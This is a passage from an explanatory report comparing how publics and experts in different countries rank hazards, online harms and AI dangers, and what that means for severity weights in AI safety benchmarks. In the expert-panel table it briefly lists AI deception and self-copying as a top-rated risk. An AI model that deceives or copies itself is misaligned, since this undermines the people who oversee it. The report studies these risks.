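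From the 1980s, psychologists put the psychometric questions to people outside the United States. Englander and colleagues (1986) found that Hungarians rated nearly all hazards as less risky than Americans did. The Hungarians worried relatively more about everyday hazards such as railways and home appliances, while the Americans worried relatively more about radiation and chemicals. Studies in Norway and Poland followed. In Japan, Kleinhesselink and Rosa (1991) found the familiar dimensions of dread and unknown risk among students. Japanese and American students both dreaded nuclear hazards, but the Japanese students saw them as old and well known, while the Americans saw them as new and poorly understood.

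The same dimensions can appear in two countries that rank hazards differently, because the dimensions only describe which qualities go together. In both countries, hazards that seem new may also seem poorly understood, even if people disagree about which hazards those are.

People can easily mistake a difference in average risk ratings for a difference in ranking. Sjöberg's Fresno respondents rated the 51 risks at an average of 41.34 out of 100, almost exactly the American average from earlier comparisons (41.35). He notes that Scandinavian averages are considerably lower. If Scandinavians rated every risk lower by the same amount, their ranking would be identical to the American one.

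*Risk Perception of Natural and Human-Made Disasters* (Bodas, Peleg and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 4,013 adults in seven European and Mediterranean countries and Japan in early 2021. On an on-screen board representing their life, participants placed five disks, each for one type of disaster, around a disk representing themselves. A shorter distance meant a greater perceived risk. On average, people placed pandemics closest, at 7.1 cm, and extreme weather farthest, at 12.7 cm.

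Stolero, Elkady and colleagues (2024), in *Do first responders and populations perceive risks similarly?*, used the same data for every country except Japan and ranked the average distances:

| Public in | Pandemics | Failure of critical services | Social disruption | Extreme weather | Natural hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Italy, Norway, Spain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Romania | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
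| Sweden | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Israel | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

(Critical services include water and energy, social disruption includes terrorism and riots, and natural hazards are events such as earthquakes.)

Four of the seven countries have identical rankings, and no two rankings differ by more than two swaps of neighbouring items, so the rank correlations between countries are all 0.8 or higher. This agreement is remarkable, but the survey's timing and method made it more likely. Covid-19 dominated the news everywhere, five broad categories leave little room to disagree, and averages hide differences between individuals.

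### Exposure and institutions

The rival explanation is that people in different societies may value their lives and health in the same way but rank dangers differently because they face different chances of harm or trust their institutions to different degrees. Earthquakes are a greater risk in Italy than in Sweden, and infections are a greater risk where hospitals are poor. A chemical plant is less dangerous where the law lets inspectors close it.

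The answers about the pandemic fit this account fairly well. Bodas and colleagues report that people in Spain, France and Italy felt more threatened than people in Scandinavia, Romania and Japan, while Israelis felt least threatened. They link the greater sense of threat in the first three countries to higher rates of illness and death there early in the pandemic.

Stolero and colleagues found that respondents in Italy, Spain, France and Romania saw natural hazards as a greater risk than respondents in Norway, Sweden and Israel did. Yet the Italian public ranked natural hazards last of the five risks, as the Norwegian public did, despite Italy's history of deadly earthquakes. Exposure seems to have affected how much people worried without changing the ranking.

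Explanations based on institutions can also become too flexible. Stolero and colleagues suggest that strict lockdowns frightened the Romanian public, but that first responders thought the same measures made people safer. Both effects are plausible, but if a protective measure can either raise or lower perceived risk, the explanation fits almost any result. Most of their explanations for particular countries are similarly flexible. For example, they cite Norwegian media coverage of refugees and terrorism in Israel, but didn't test whether either caused people's answers.

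Comparing places within one country is more informative, because many laws and customs stay the same. Janmaimool and Watanabe (2014), in *Evaluating Determinants of Environmental Risk Perception for Risk Management in Contaminated Sites*, surveyed 181 residents of communities around the Maptaphut industrial estate in Thailand, where gas pollution varied between communities. In the communities with high or moderate pollution, perceived risk depended on how likely people thought contamination was, how likely it was to affect them and how bad the consequences would be. These factors didn't explain perceived risk in the least polluted communities, where shared experience mattered more. Exposure may therefore explain judgements better where people live with the danger than where they mostly hear about it.

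### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

A survey of two countries can't separate values from exposure, because the countries differ in both. Researchers need cases where one changes and the other stays roughly the same. If neighbours who breathe the same air and use the same hospital still rank pollution differently according to their worldviews, exposure can't explain the difference. If people's rankings change soon after a new law makes a hazard safer, while their worldviews stay the same, exposure is the better explanation. Migrants offer another test, since they bring their values but face the dangers of their new country.

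Asking about likelihood and severity separately would also help, since differences in exposure should mainly affect the answers about likelihood. The disk method can't separate the two, because Bodas and colleagues told participants to consider likelihood, severity and intrusion into their lives together.

Separate questions aren't enough, though, if cultural cognition is real. The nanotechnology experiment suggests that values affect factual beliefs too, so people's estimates of likelihood may already reflect their worldviews. Researchers would have to compare those estimates with measured exposure, such as air samples or accident records. They could also give people in several countries the same accurate information. If rankings differ only because people are misinformed about their exposure, the rankings should move towards the measured risks. Cultural cognition predicts instead that people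 with opposing values will disagree more.

Even good data may not separate the effects of values from those of institutions, because each shapes the other. A society that strongly fears pollution may pass strict laws that make pollution less dangerous there. Its people might then rank pollution low because of laws that their earlier fear produced.

### Countries and cultures

Both accounts are about groups that rarely match national borders. Americans held both outlooks in the nanotechnology experiment, and the Thai communities with different exposure all lived around one industrial estate. Differences between occupations can also exceed differences between countries. The Spanish and Norwegian publics ranked the five disasters identically, but Stolero and colleagues surveyed 173 Spanish first responders whose ranking had a correlation of only 0.6 with the Spanish public's. The responders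 put extreme weather second and failures of critical services fourth. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the responders answered on a five-point scale instead of placing disks, and the researchers recruited them through personal contacts.

The same trait can also be linked to higher risk perception in one country and lower risk perception in another. Bodas and colleagues found that highly religious Israelis perceived less risk than non-religious Israelis, while highly religious Swedes perceived more than non-religious Swedes. They found no significant difference in the other six countries. An evaluator who recruited religious raters in Sweden to represent religious people everywhere would get the direction of the difference wrong for Israel.

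Sampling can make a country look more uniform than it is. Bodas and colleagues offered the questionnaire in one language per country, which in Israel was Hebrew. Of the 504 Israeli participants, 491 were Jewish and one was Muslim, although Arab citizens make up about a fifth of Israel's population. The Israeli row in the table above is therefore essentially a ranking by Jewish Israelis. Anyone who used it to set severity weights for Israel, or for a group of countries with similar World Values Survey averages, would apply the majority's ranking to groups that the sample largely left out.

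## How eight countries ranked the same 66 harms

The disaster surveys covered only five broad categories. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about 66 kinds of harmful content, from terrorism and child exploitation to spam. The list came from an earlier comparison of social media platforms' rules. It covers what people post, not what AI systems produce, but it includes hate speech and other harms that AI benchmarks also test for.

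### Fines and removal costs

The study surveyed between 204 and 220 people in each country through online panels. A full survey would have taken about half an hour, so each person saw a random 33 of the 66 kinds of content, and each kind got about 100 ratings per country. The questionnaire described each kind as something seen on Facebook, such as a post that says people from a certain country are insects. People then said how much they would fine the person who posted it, how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, before other content, and how upsetting it was on a five-point scale.

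Of the two money questions, the fine was meant to measure deserved punishment and the spending to measure urgency. Jiang and colleagues let people type any number because a scale with five or seven options has too few steps to distinguish 66 harms, and its upper limit prevents people from rating one harm as many times worse than another.

Some people typed absurd sums, including a fine of $10¹⁷. The researchers therefore lowered the top 5% of answers to the value at which that top 5% begins. Then they rescaled each person's answers to the same range, since people differ in their idea of a large sum and in their currency:

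x′ = 550,000 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here x is a person's answer for one harm, and "lowest" and "highest" are that person's own extremes. The 550,000 is the median of the highest sums people entered. If someone would fine a spammer 0, an insulter 500 and a blackmailer 1,000, those fines are rescaled to 0, 275,000 and 550,000. A harm's severity in a country is the mean of its average rescaled fine and its average rescaled spending, and sorting the harms by severity gives the national ranking.

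Rescaling also removes differences in how severely people judge harms overall, which don't affect rankings. *Perceived Severity of Cyberbullying* (Palladino, Menesini and colleagues, 2017) found such a difference among 1,964 adolescents in Estonia, Germany, Italy and Turkey. The Turkish students rated all the scenarios as more severe.

### Agreement at the ends, disagreement in the middle

No two countries produced the same ranking, but they agreed most about the mildest and the worst harms. Clickbait ranked last in six countries and second to last in Egypt and Vietnam, and spam and copyright violations were in the bottom ten in all eight. In every country, the six worst harms were mostly mass-scale harms, such as terrorism, and included at least one harm to a vulnerable group, such as child exploitation.

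Countries disagreed much more about the harms in between. For 18 of the 66, the highest and lowest national ranks were at least 33 places apart, so at least one country put the harm in the worse half of its list and another put it in the milder half. Some examples:

| Content | Largest gap between national ranks | Countries that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualisation of minors | 45 | Less severe in Vietnam and Indonesia |
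| Depictions of self-injury | 45 | Less severe in Egypt |
| Marijuana sales | 43 | More severe in Vietnam and Indonesia, less in Brazil and the US |
| Images of mutilated people | 39 | More severe in Brazil and the US, less in Egypt |
| Promotion of eating disorders | 38 | More severe in Turkey |
| Clickbait | 1 | None |

The first row is surprising because harm to children seems the most likely subject of agreement. The ranking of images of child abuse also varied by 35 places. Agreement on the top-ranked harms therefore covers particular kinds of content, above all child exploitation imagery, but not everything an evaluator might classify as child safety.

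This pattern is partly arithmetic. A harm can only rank near the top overall if nearly all countries put it there, so its national ranks can't vary much. A harm can rank in the middle either because all countries consider it moderately bad or because some rank it very high and others very low. Many of the harms in the middle did divide the countries this way, which is still informative.

To look for broader patterns, two of the researchers sorted the 66 harms into nine topics. The table gives the median rank of the harms in each topic, where 1 is the worst:

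| Topic | Brazil | Egypt | India | Indonesia | Philippines | Turkey | US | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable groups | 9 | 18.5 | 13 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 22 | 16 | 19.5 | 15.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 15 |
| Mass-scale harm | 19 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 18 | 42 | 27 | 23 |
| Self-harm | 31 | 31.5 | 36.5 | 23.5 | 33 | 28.5 | 30 | 40.5 |
| Violence | 27 | 43 | 43 | 42 | 46 | 41 | 23 | 40 |
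| Regulated goods | 46.5 | 48.5 | 31 | 25 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 42 | 23 |
| Sexual content | 39.5 | 21.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 32 | 37.5 | 32 | 43.5 |
| Other directed harm | 38.5 | 43 | 43 | 39 | 41.5 | 36 | 46.5 | 32 |
| Platform abuse and spam | 59.5 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 56.5 |

By the medians Jiang and colleagues report, harms to vulnerable groups are the most severe topic in six of the eight countries, while mass-scale harm comes first in Egypt and financial harm in Vietnam. They nonetheless describe harms to vulnerable groups as consistently the most severe topic. Financial harm, which includes fraud and privacy violations, has a similar median in all eight countries and outranks violent content in each.

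The medians depend on how the researchers grouped the harms into topics, and the researchers acknowledge that their perspective is centred on the US. For example, they counted the sale of human organs as mass-scale harm, although Facebook's rules list it with drugs and firearms as a regulated good. Mass-scale harm is also the largest topic, and its 13 harms are very different, so Turkey can have a median of 42 for the topic and still place several of them among its six worst.

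### How similar the rankings are

The countries' rankings appear more similar than Jiang and colleagues suggest in concluding that there was much more disagreement than agreement. Across the 28 pairs of countries, the rank correlations they report ran from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines, with a mean of 0.76. If these are Spearman correlations, as is usual, a harm's rank typically differed by about 9 places between India and the Philippines and by about 16 between Egypt and Vietnam. For two random orders of 66 items, the typical difference would be 27 places.

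So the countries agreed on much of the ranking but still disagreed strongly about particular harms. The correlations also depend on which harms are listed. Everyone considers clickbait trivial and child exploitation terrible, so including such items raises the correlation without giving an evaluator new information. A benchmark that tests only for serious harms would leave out the trivial ones that countries easily agree on, and its correlations between countries would probably be lower.

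On the other hand, the averages are imprecise, which tends to make the countries' rankings look less alike than they are. The correlations between whole populations' views may therefore be somewhat higher than the published ones.

These figures compare national averages. Individuals may agree with each other much less, as they did in the 2013 study of thirty hazards. Jiang and colleagues report no measure of agreement within countries, so their study can't show whether an Egyptian and a Vietnamese person differ more than two Egyptians do.

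### What the answer scale does to severity weights

When the researchers sorted each country's harms from mildest to worst, the severity scores rose slowly at first and then faster and faster. An exponential curve fitted them well:

y = A e^(kx)

Here y is the severity score, x is the harm's position from 1 (mildest) to 66 (worst), A sets the starting level and k is the rate of growth. The rate was lowest in India (k = 0.015) and highest in Vietnam (k = 0.031). By contrast, answers to the five-point question, which asked how upsetting the content was, rose in a nearly straight line.

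The two kinds of answers imply very different severity weights. In the United States, child exploitation imagery averaged 4.68 on the five-point scale and clickbait 2.48, so the worst harm scored 1.88 times as high as the mildest. In the money answers, the same two harms scored 258,633 and 17,453, a ratio of almost 15.

Suppose system A produces the worst content in 2% of tests and clickbait in 10%, while system B produces the worst content in 3% and clickbait in 6%. A is safer if the worst content counts more than four times as much as clickbait. An evaluator who took weights from the five-point answers would therefore choose B, and one who took them from the money answers would choose A, even though the same people gave both sets of answers.

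A change in rank would also affect a harm's weight more in some countries than in others. On the fitted curves, moving a harm up 45 places doubles its severity in India but quadruples it in Vietnam.

Jiang and colleagues reasonably blame the five-point scale for hiding how severe the worst harms are. An average of 4.68 means that at least 68% of the American raters chose "extremely upsetting", and those people had no way to rate anything as worse. The ratio of 1.88 also depends on how researchers number the options. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed these answers alongside seven other datasets and numbered the options from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. With their numbering, the same answers give a ratio of 2.5.

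But the ratio of 15 also depends on how the answers were rescaled. Someone whose lowest fine was $100, for clickbait, and whose highest was $300, for child exploitation, considers the second three times as bad. Rescaling turns those answers into 0 and 550,000, which loses that ratio. For anyone whose lowest answer was above zero, rescaling exaggerates how much worse the other harms are. Dividing each person's answers by their highest answer, without subtracting the lowest, would have preserved the ratios.

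Two other features of the method have the opposite effect, narrowing the gap between the worst harm and those just below it. About half of the participants were not asked about child exploitation imagery, so whichever of their own 33 harms they considered worst was rescaled to 550,000 instead. The highest answers were also capped.

The survey also used each scale for a different question. People can find a post mildly upsetting and still want to fine its author heavily, so the gap between 1.88 and 15 can't be due to the scale alone. Fines are an awkward measure of crimes that many people would rather punish with prison. Jiang and colleagues suggest using such figures to say how many cases of spam equal one case of child exploitation imagery. The survey supports giving the worst harms far more weight than an average on a five-point scale would, but it doesn't establish such ratios.

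### Flat curves, noise and weak clusters

India had the flattest curve. Indians may consider the 66 harms more nearly equal than other people do, or disagreement among Indians could have flattened the curve. Suppose two people rate only hate speech and nudity. If both consider hate speech worse, the rescaled averages are 550,000 and 0. If they disagree about which is worse, both averages are 275,000, and the harms look equally severe although neither person thinks they are. The researchers published the individual answers, so anyone could check which explanation is right.

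With about 100 ratings per harm in each country, chance can also move a harm up or down the ranking. On the fitted American curve, neighbouring harms in the middle of the ranking are about 2,200 points apart. If people's scores for a harm had a standard deviation of 100,000 (an assumed figure), its average would typically be off by about 10,000 points, or four to five places. The highest and lowest of eight national ranks would then differ by about 13 places even if all eight populations agreed. Chance could therefore easily produce a gap of 10 or 15 places, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 45.

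Jiang and colleagues also grouped the countries by the similarity of their rankings. Brazil was grouped with the United States, India with the Philippines, and Vietnam with Indonesia, while Egypt and Turkey each stood alone. The researchers suggest that platforms might moderate content by such groups. The evidence for the groups is weak, however. The silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 when groups are clearly separate and near 0 when they overlap, was only 0.13. The researchers note that correlations within the groups all exceed 0.8, but so do five correlations between countries in different groups. For example, the Philippine and American rankings (0.84) are more alike than the Vietnamese and Indonesian ones (0.81).

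A more basic limitation is that the 66 harms come from platform rules, which mostly reflect American ideas of harm, and the researchers translated the descriptions from English. If Egyptians or Indonesians fear something these rules don't cover, the survey couldn't detect it, so it may understate how much the countries disagree. The survey also used only one language per country, so the results for India describe Facebook users who answered in Hindi.

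### Later surveys

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey with new participants. In the closest later study, *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts*, Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues asked nearly 4,000 people in 13 countries and a group of Caribbean countries about four kinds of online harassment. For each kind, participants rated on five-point scales how concerned they would be for their psychological wellbeing, safety and family's reputation, and whether they would consider it sexual harassment.

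People in every country consistently rated sharing sexual photos without permission as harmful. People outside the United States considered insults and rumours more harmful than Americans did, especially to their family's reputation. This resembles the earlier pattern of agreement about a very severe harm and disagreement about milder ones. But four scenarios are too few to test that pattern properly, and five-point scales may hide differences among people who all choose the highest options. In the eight-country survey, where people could name any sum, intimate images shared without consent ranked relatively high in Egypt and relatively low in Brazil and the United States.

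Saakyan and colleagues reanalyzed only the five-point answers. They found just two harms, out of 66, that most people in one cultural group would probably call at least "very upsetting" and most people in the others would not. This is consistent with the large differences in rank, because people in two countries can both be very upset by marijuana sales and by images of mutilated bodies and still disagree about which is worse.

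## How publics and experts rank the dangers of AI

In the eight-country survey, Facebook users judged 66 harms one by one, so the harms could be ranked. Most polls about AI ask only how worried people are about the technology as a whole, and two countries with very different levels of concern can still rank the harms the same way. If half of Americans and a sixth of South Koreans worry about AI, those figures don't show whether either public fears job losses more than faked videos. Severity weights compare one harm with another, so they can't be derived from overall levels of concern.

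### Levels of concern

In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. They could answer that they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the answers of 28,333 people outside the United States and 5,023 Americans. Six of the countries show how much they varied:

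| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |

Of the 25 countries, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI. But 77% of South Koreans were at least as concerned as excited, which ties the country with Spain for 17th, well above India (58%) and Israel (55%). The poll can't show whether South Koreans have mixed feelings about AI or just prefer the middle option, which people in some countries choose more readily than people in others. India's low figure has a different weakness, because about a quarter of Indians gave no answer and only 14% had heard or read a lot about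 AI.

Some people also agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. Suppose a fifth of a country's people do this, and among the rest 40% are nervous about AI and 50% are excited. A poll will then show 52% nervous and 60% excited, both higher than in a neighbouring country where people feel the same but nobody has this habit. Excitement still exceeds nervousness in both countries, so the habit inflates the percentages without changing their order.

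Translation can distort both the overall level of concern and the ranking of dangers. The English word "concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to real worry, while a French translator has to choose between words such as *préoccupé* and the more anxious *inquiet*. If the choice makes every danger sound slightly worse, the level of concern changes but the ranking doesn't. If the local word for "surveillance" makes respondents think of secret police, while the English word makes them think of a shop camera, surveillance will also move up the ranking.

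Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and in person in ten, but surveyed Australians and Americans through standing panels, mostly online. Australians and Americans were among the three most concerned publics, though Italians, who answered by phone, were as concerned as Americans.

### Polls that contradict each other

The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI, 52% agreed that AI products make them nervous, and 59% agreed that these products have more benefits than drawbacks. Respondents in Indonesia and China were the most excited. Yet in Pew's poll, only 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited, a smaller share than in Germany.

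Differences in the questions explain part of this. Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, so people could agree to both, while Pew made them choose. The samples probably explain some of the rest. Ipsos polls online, and Stanford HAI warns, in discussing another online survey, that such samples can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. Poushter and colleagues found that younger adults and people who are online almost constantly are more enthusiastic about AI.

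Brazil had the fourth-highest share of people mainly concerned about AI among Pew's 25 countries. A year later, the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and Brazil had the fourth-highest net share who expected AI to make society better (GZERO Media, 2026). Brazilians may have changed their minds, or they may worry about AI in their own lives while expecting it to help the economy. Whatever the reason, an evaluator's description of Brazil as worried or hopeful would depend on which question they used.

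Levels of concern can also change quickly. The share of Indians whom AI makes nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 in the Ipsos polls, the largest rise of any country. These levels may also partly reflect trust in government. In Pew's poll, 89% of Indians but only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 47% of Greeks were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 19% of Indians. Greeks might be more concerned even if they held the same view as Indians of what AI might do, because they have less confidence that anyone will stop it.

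### Which dangers come first

In Public First's survey, just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. This compares AI with other problems rather than ranking the dangers of AI. When asked what they feared about AI itself, people commonly mentioned losing jobs, losing control of advanced systems and misuse by bad actors, but GZERO Media doesn't report how many people named each fear or rank the fears.

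*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports an actual ranking of AI dangers. It cites a survey that Gillespie and colleagues published in 2023, in which cybersecurity was the top concern worldwide, followed closely by manipulation, loss of privacy, loss of jobs, system failure and the erosion of human rights. Bias and inaccuracy generally ranked lower. The survey is old for this field, and a worldwide ranking can hide differences between countries. The ranking also depends on which use of AI people have in mind. When researchers asked Australians about AI in government, the main concerns were privacy breaches and unauthorised surveillance.

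In one comparison between countries, on job losses, respondents had to choose between two answers, so a tendency to agree with statements or pick middle options can't easily explain the results. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of respondents in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States and Canada, 67% and 68% expected the opposite. This difference in expectations looks real, but it doesn't show that Canadians consider unemployment a worse fate than Nigerians do.

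### American experts and the American public

In 2024, Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and to 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, people who had written for or presented at AI conferences and whose work relates to AI. One question was whether AI would have a positive effect on various areas of life over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI gives the share of each group who thought so. The ranks are added here, with 1 for the area where most people were hopeful:

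| Area | Public | Experts | Public's rank | Experts' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44% | 84% | 1 | 1 |
| School education | 24% | 61% | 2 | 4 |
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 3 | 2 |
| The economy | 21% | 69% | 4 | 3 |
| Arts and entertainment | 20% | 48% | 5.5 | 5 |
| The environment | 20% | 36% | 5.5 | 6 |
| Criminal justice | 19% | 32% | 7 | 7 |
| News | 10% | 18% | 8 | 9 |
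| Elections | 9% | 11% | 9 | 10 |
| Personal relationships | 7% | 22% | 10 | 8 |

Experts and the public rank the effects of AI in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Both groups are least hopeful about news, elections and relationships. Experts are more hopeful about every effect, however, and the gap on jobs is 50 percentage points. Stanford HAI describes the two groups as far apart on almost every effect, agreeing only about the damage to elections and relationships, which is fair as a description of how hopeful they are but not of how they rank the effects. In the 1970s, by contrast, experts and lay people disagreed about where nuclear power ranked among dangers.

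Questions about harm show the same pattern. They measure danger more directly than the share of hopeful people does, because someone who expects no benefit may expect no harm either. In separate surveys, 55% of the public and 53% of experts expected AI to harm people's mental well-being by 2035. The figures were 53% and 36% for the ability to reflect on one's own thinking, 51% and 34% for social and emotional intelligence, and 48% and 30% for decision-making. The public was more pessimistic on all four, but both groups ranked them in the same order. All of this evidence is American, and experts and the public may agree less elsewhere.

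### A panel of 272 experts

The most detailed ranking of AI dangers comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of expert opinion by MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

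The researchers took 24 risks from an existing catalogue, ranging from discrimination and toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Their main question was how likely each risk was to cause each of five levels of harm by 2030 if nobody took new precautions, as reproduced in MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among the levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). If an expert gave 20 points to catastrophic harm, 30 to severe, 30 to substantial and 20 to minor, the risk's mean severity would be 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.5.

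These five risks had the highest means:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics, a race that rewards haste | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
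| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked near the bottom, in 20th place. The panel also gave low ratings to the welfare of AI systems, but Saeri and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as conclusive, because the severity scale covered only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, five risks would still be above 10% and all 24 above 5%. Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

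How alarming this is depends on what counts as a catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, and so would $100 billion in damage or "authoritarian lock-in". Experts had to rate each risk by its most severe kind of harm, so a risk could be catastrophic without killing anybody. The $100 billion comes to $20 billion a year over five years, and one panellist reasoned this way about the cost of biased decisions. The researchers had first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year.

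The scale also sets exchange rates between harms. The "substantial" level starts at one death or $1 million in losses. The "catastrophic" level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which equates each death with $100,000, a tenth as much. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm may not be equivalent and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. People with different values would set these thresholds differently, which could change the ranking even if experts' expectations about what will happen stayed the same.

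MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, states in one place that "18 of 24 risks have more than a 10% chance" of causing catastrophe. The paper describes the figures more cautiously, as summaries of what experts believe. It also cites research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than did superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The risks also overlap. A bioweapon made with AI could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons", so adding the 18 probabilities together could count the same catastrophe twice.

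### How firm the experts' ranking is

The five highest means lie within 0.05 of each other on a five-point scale, and the intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap. So the panel identified a group of serious risks but did not establish which ranks first.

The ranking is also uncertain because experts rated only the risks they knew about, so a different set of people judged each risk. The number of experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If specialists in weapons are more pessimistic than specialists in privacy, weapons will rank higher for that reason alone. The same problem arises when one country's poll uses stronger language than another's.

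In one question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), the loss of a shared reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%, so the top risks were chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. Even after several rounds of discussion, the specialists had no common view of which dangers matter most. Overreliance came eighth on this question, twelve places higher than in the severity ranking. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may notice well-publicised dangers outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

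The panel's 37 countries were also unevenly represented. Of the 211 people whose region is known, 43% were from North America and 36% from Europe. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Experts from Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil, where respondents to the Public First poll were most hopeful, could therefore have had little influence on the result. With so few people from these regions, spread over 24 risks, the study can't show whether experts there would rank the dangers differently.

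These experts also don't represent all experts. They work on identifying or reducing harm from AI, and some volunteered, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may have attracted people who were more worried. Pew surveyed people active at AI conferences, and 69% of them expected AI to benefit the economy. Anyone who wants a metric to use "expert weights" first has to decide whether the experts are people who study the technology or people who study its dangers.

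### From survey answers to severity weights

A safety metric should not weight harms by a country's overall level of concern about AI. Multiplying every harm by a higher number because Americans are more worried than South Koreans would make all systems look worse in America without changing how they rank.

The Delphi ratings distinguish between harms, but the weights they give depend on the measure used. Dangerous capabilities are about 1% worse than false information by mean severity, but 68% worse by the chance of catastrophe. Averaging severity counts the step from 99 deaths to a million as no bigger than the step from a minor injury to a serious one, which hardly anyone believes. Using only the chance of catastrophe leaves out all harm below the top severity level.

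Both figures also measure the wrong quantity for a benchmark. Experts estimated the total harm a risk might do worldwide in five years, while a severity weight should measure how bad one failure is if it leads to harm. Suppose AI-written scams cost a million victims $1,000 each, and a single AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid costs $1 billion. The totals are equal, and both count as severe on the panel's scale. But one scam does a millionth of the damage of the attack, and a metric weighted by these totals would treat helping with one scam as equal to helping with the attack.

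The experts' totals also depend on how often AI systems fail, so a metric that multiplied them by a failure rate would count that frequency twice. Some of the highest-ranked risks have no failure rate. Testers can measure how often a chatbot helps with malware by sending it a thousand requests, but they can't use prompts to measure how much a company contributes to an AI race or to the concentration of power.

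The surveys are more useful for deciding which harms belong on the list. Both the publics in the 2023 survey and the 2025 panel rank cyberattacks near the top, which is a good reason to test for them anywhere. Job loss is a common fear in many countries but hardly appears in AILuminate's categories, because no single answer causes it. Evaluators could also score systems with weights based on the public's ranking, weights based on the panel's ranking, and equal weights, then check whether the same system always comes first. If it does, they don't need to decide whose ranking is right for that comparison.

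Finding actual weights would require a different survey. Researchers would have to show people in many countries the same pairs of AI failures, ask them to assume that each harm occurs, and have them say which is worse and by how much. Because respondents would have to choose between two failures, they couldn't agree with every item or pick the middle of a scale. Translation would still be a problem, so bilingual speakers would have to check that each pair describes the same two harms in both languages.

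## How rater disagreement enters safety labels

The surveys so far asked people about kinds of harm, such as fraud or self-injury. Scoring an AI system requires a judgement on each response, which most evaluators reduce to safe or unsafe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on such pass-fail rates. They warn that the choice of raters and the pattern of their disagreements can quietly favour some people's views over others'.

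### From thirteen votes to one label

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to comment on the Roman Catholic Church, and the chatbot writes "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Church will need to wise up. This text comes from a dataset on offensive language, and Saakyan and colleagues report how two groups of raters judged it. None of the eight raters from countries with secular values judged it unsafe, but all five from countries with traditional values did. An evaluator who pools the votes counts eight for safe and five for unsafe, and labels the text "safe". The label doesn't show that one group objected unanimously, and the chatbot's failure rate doesn't rise.

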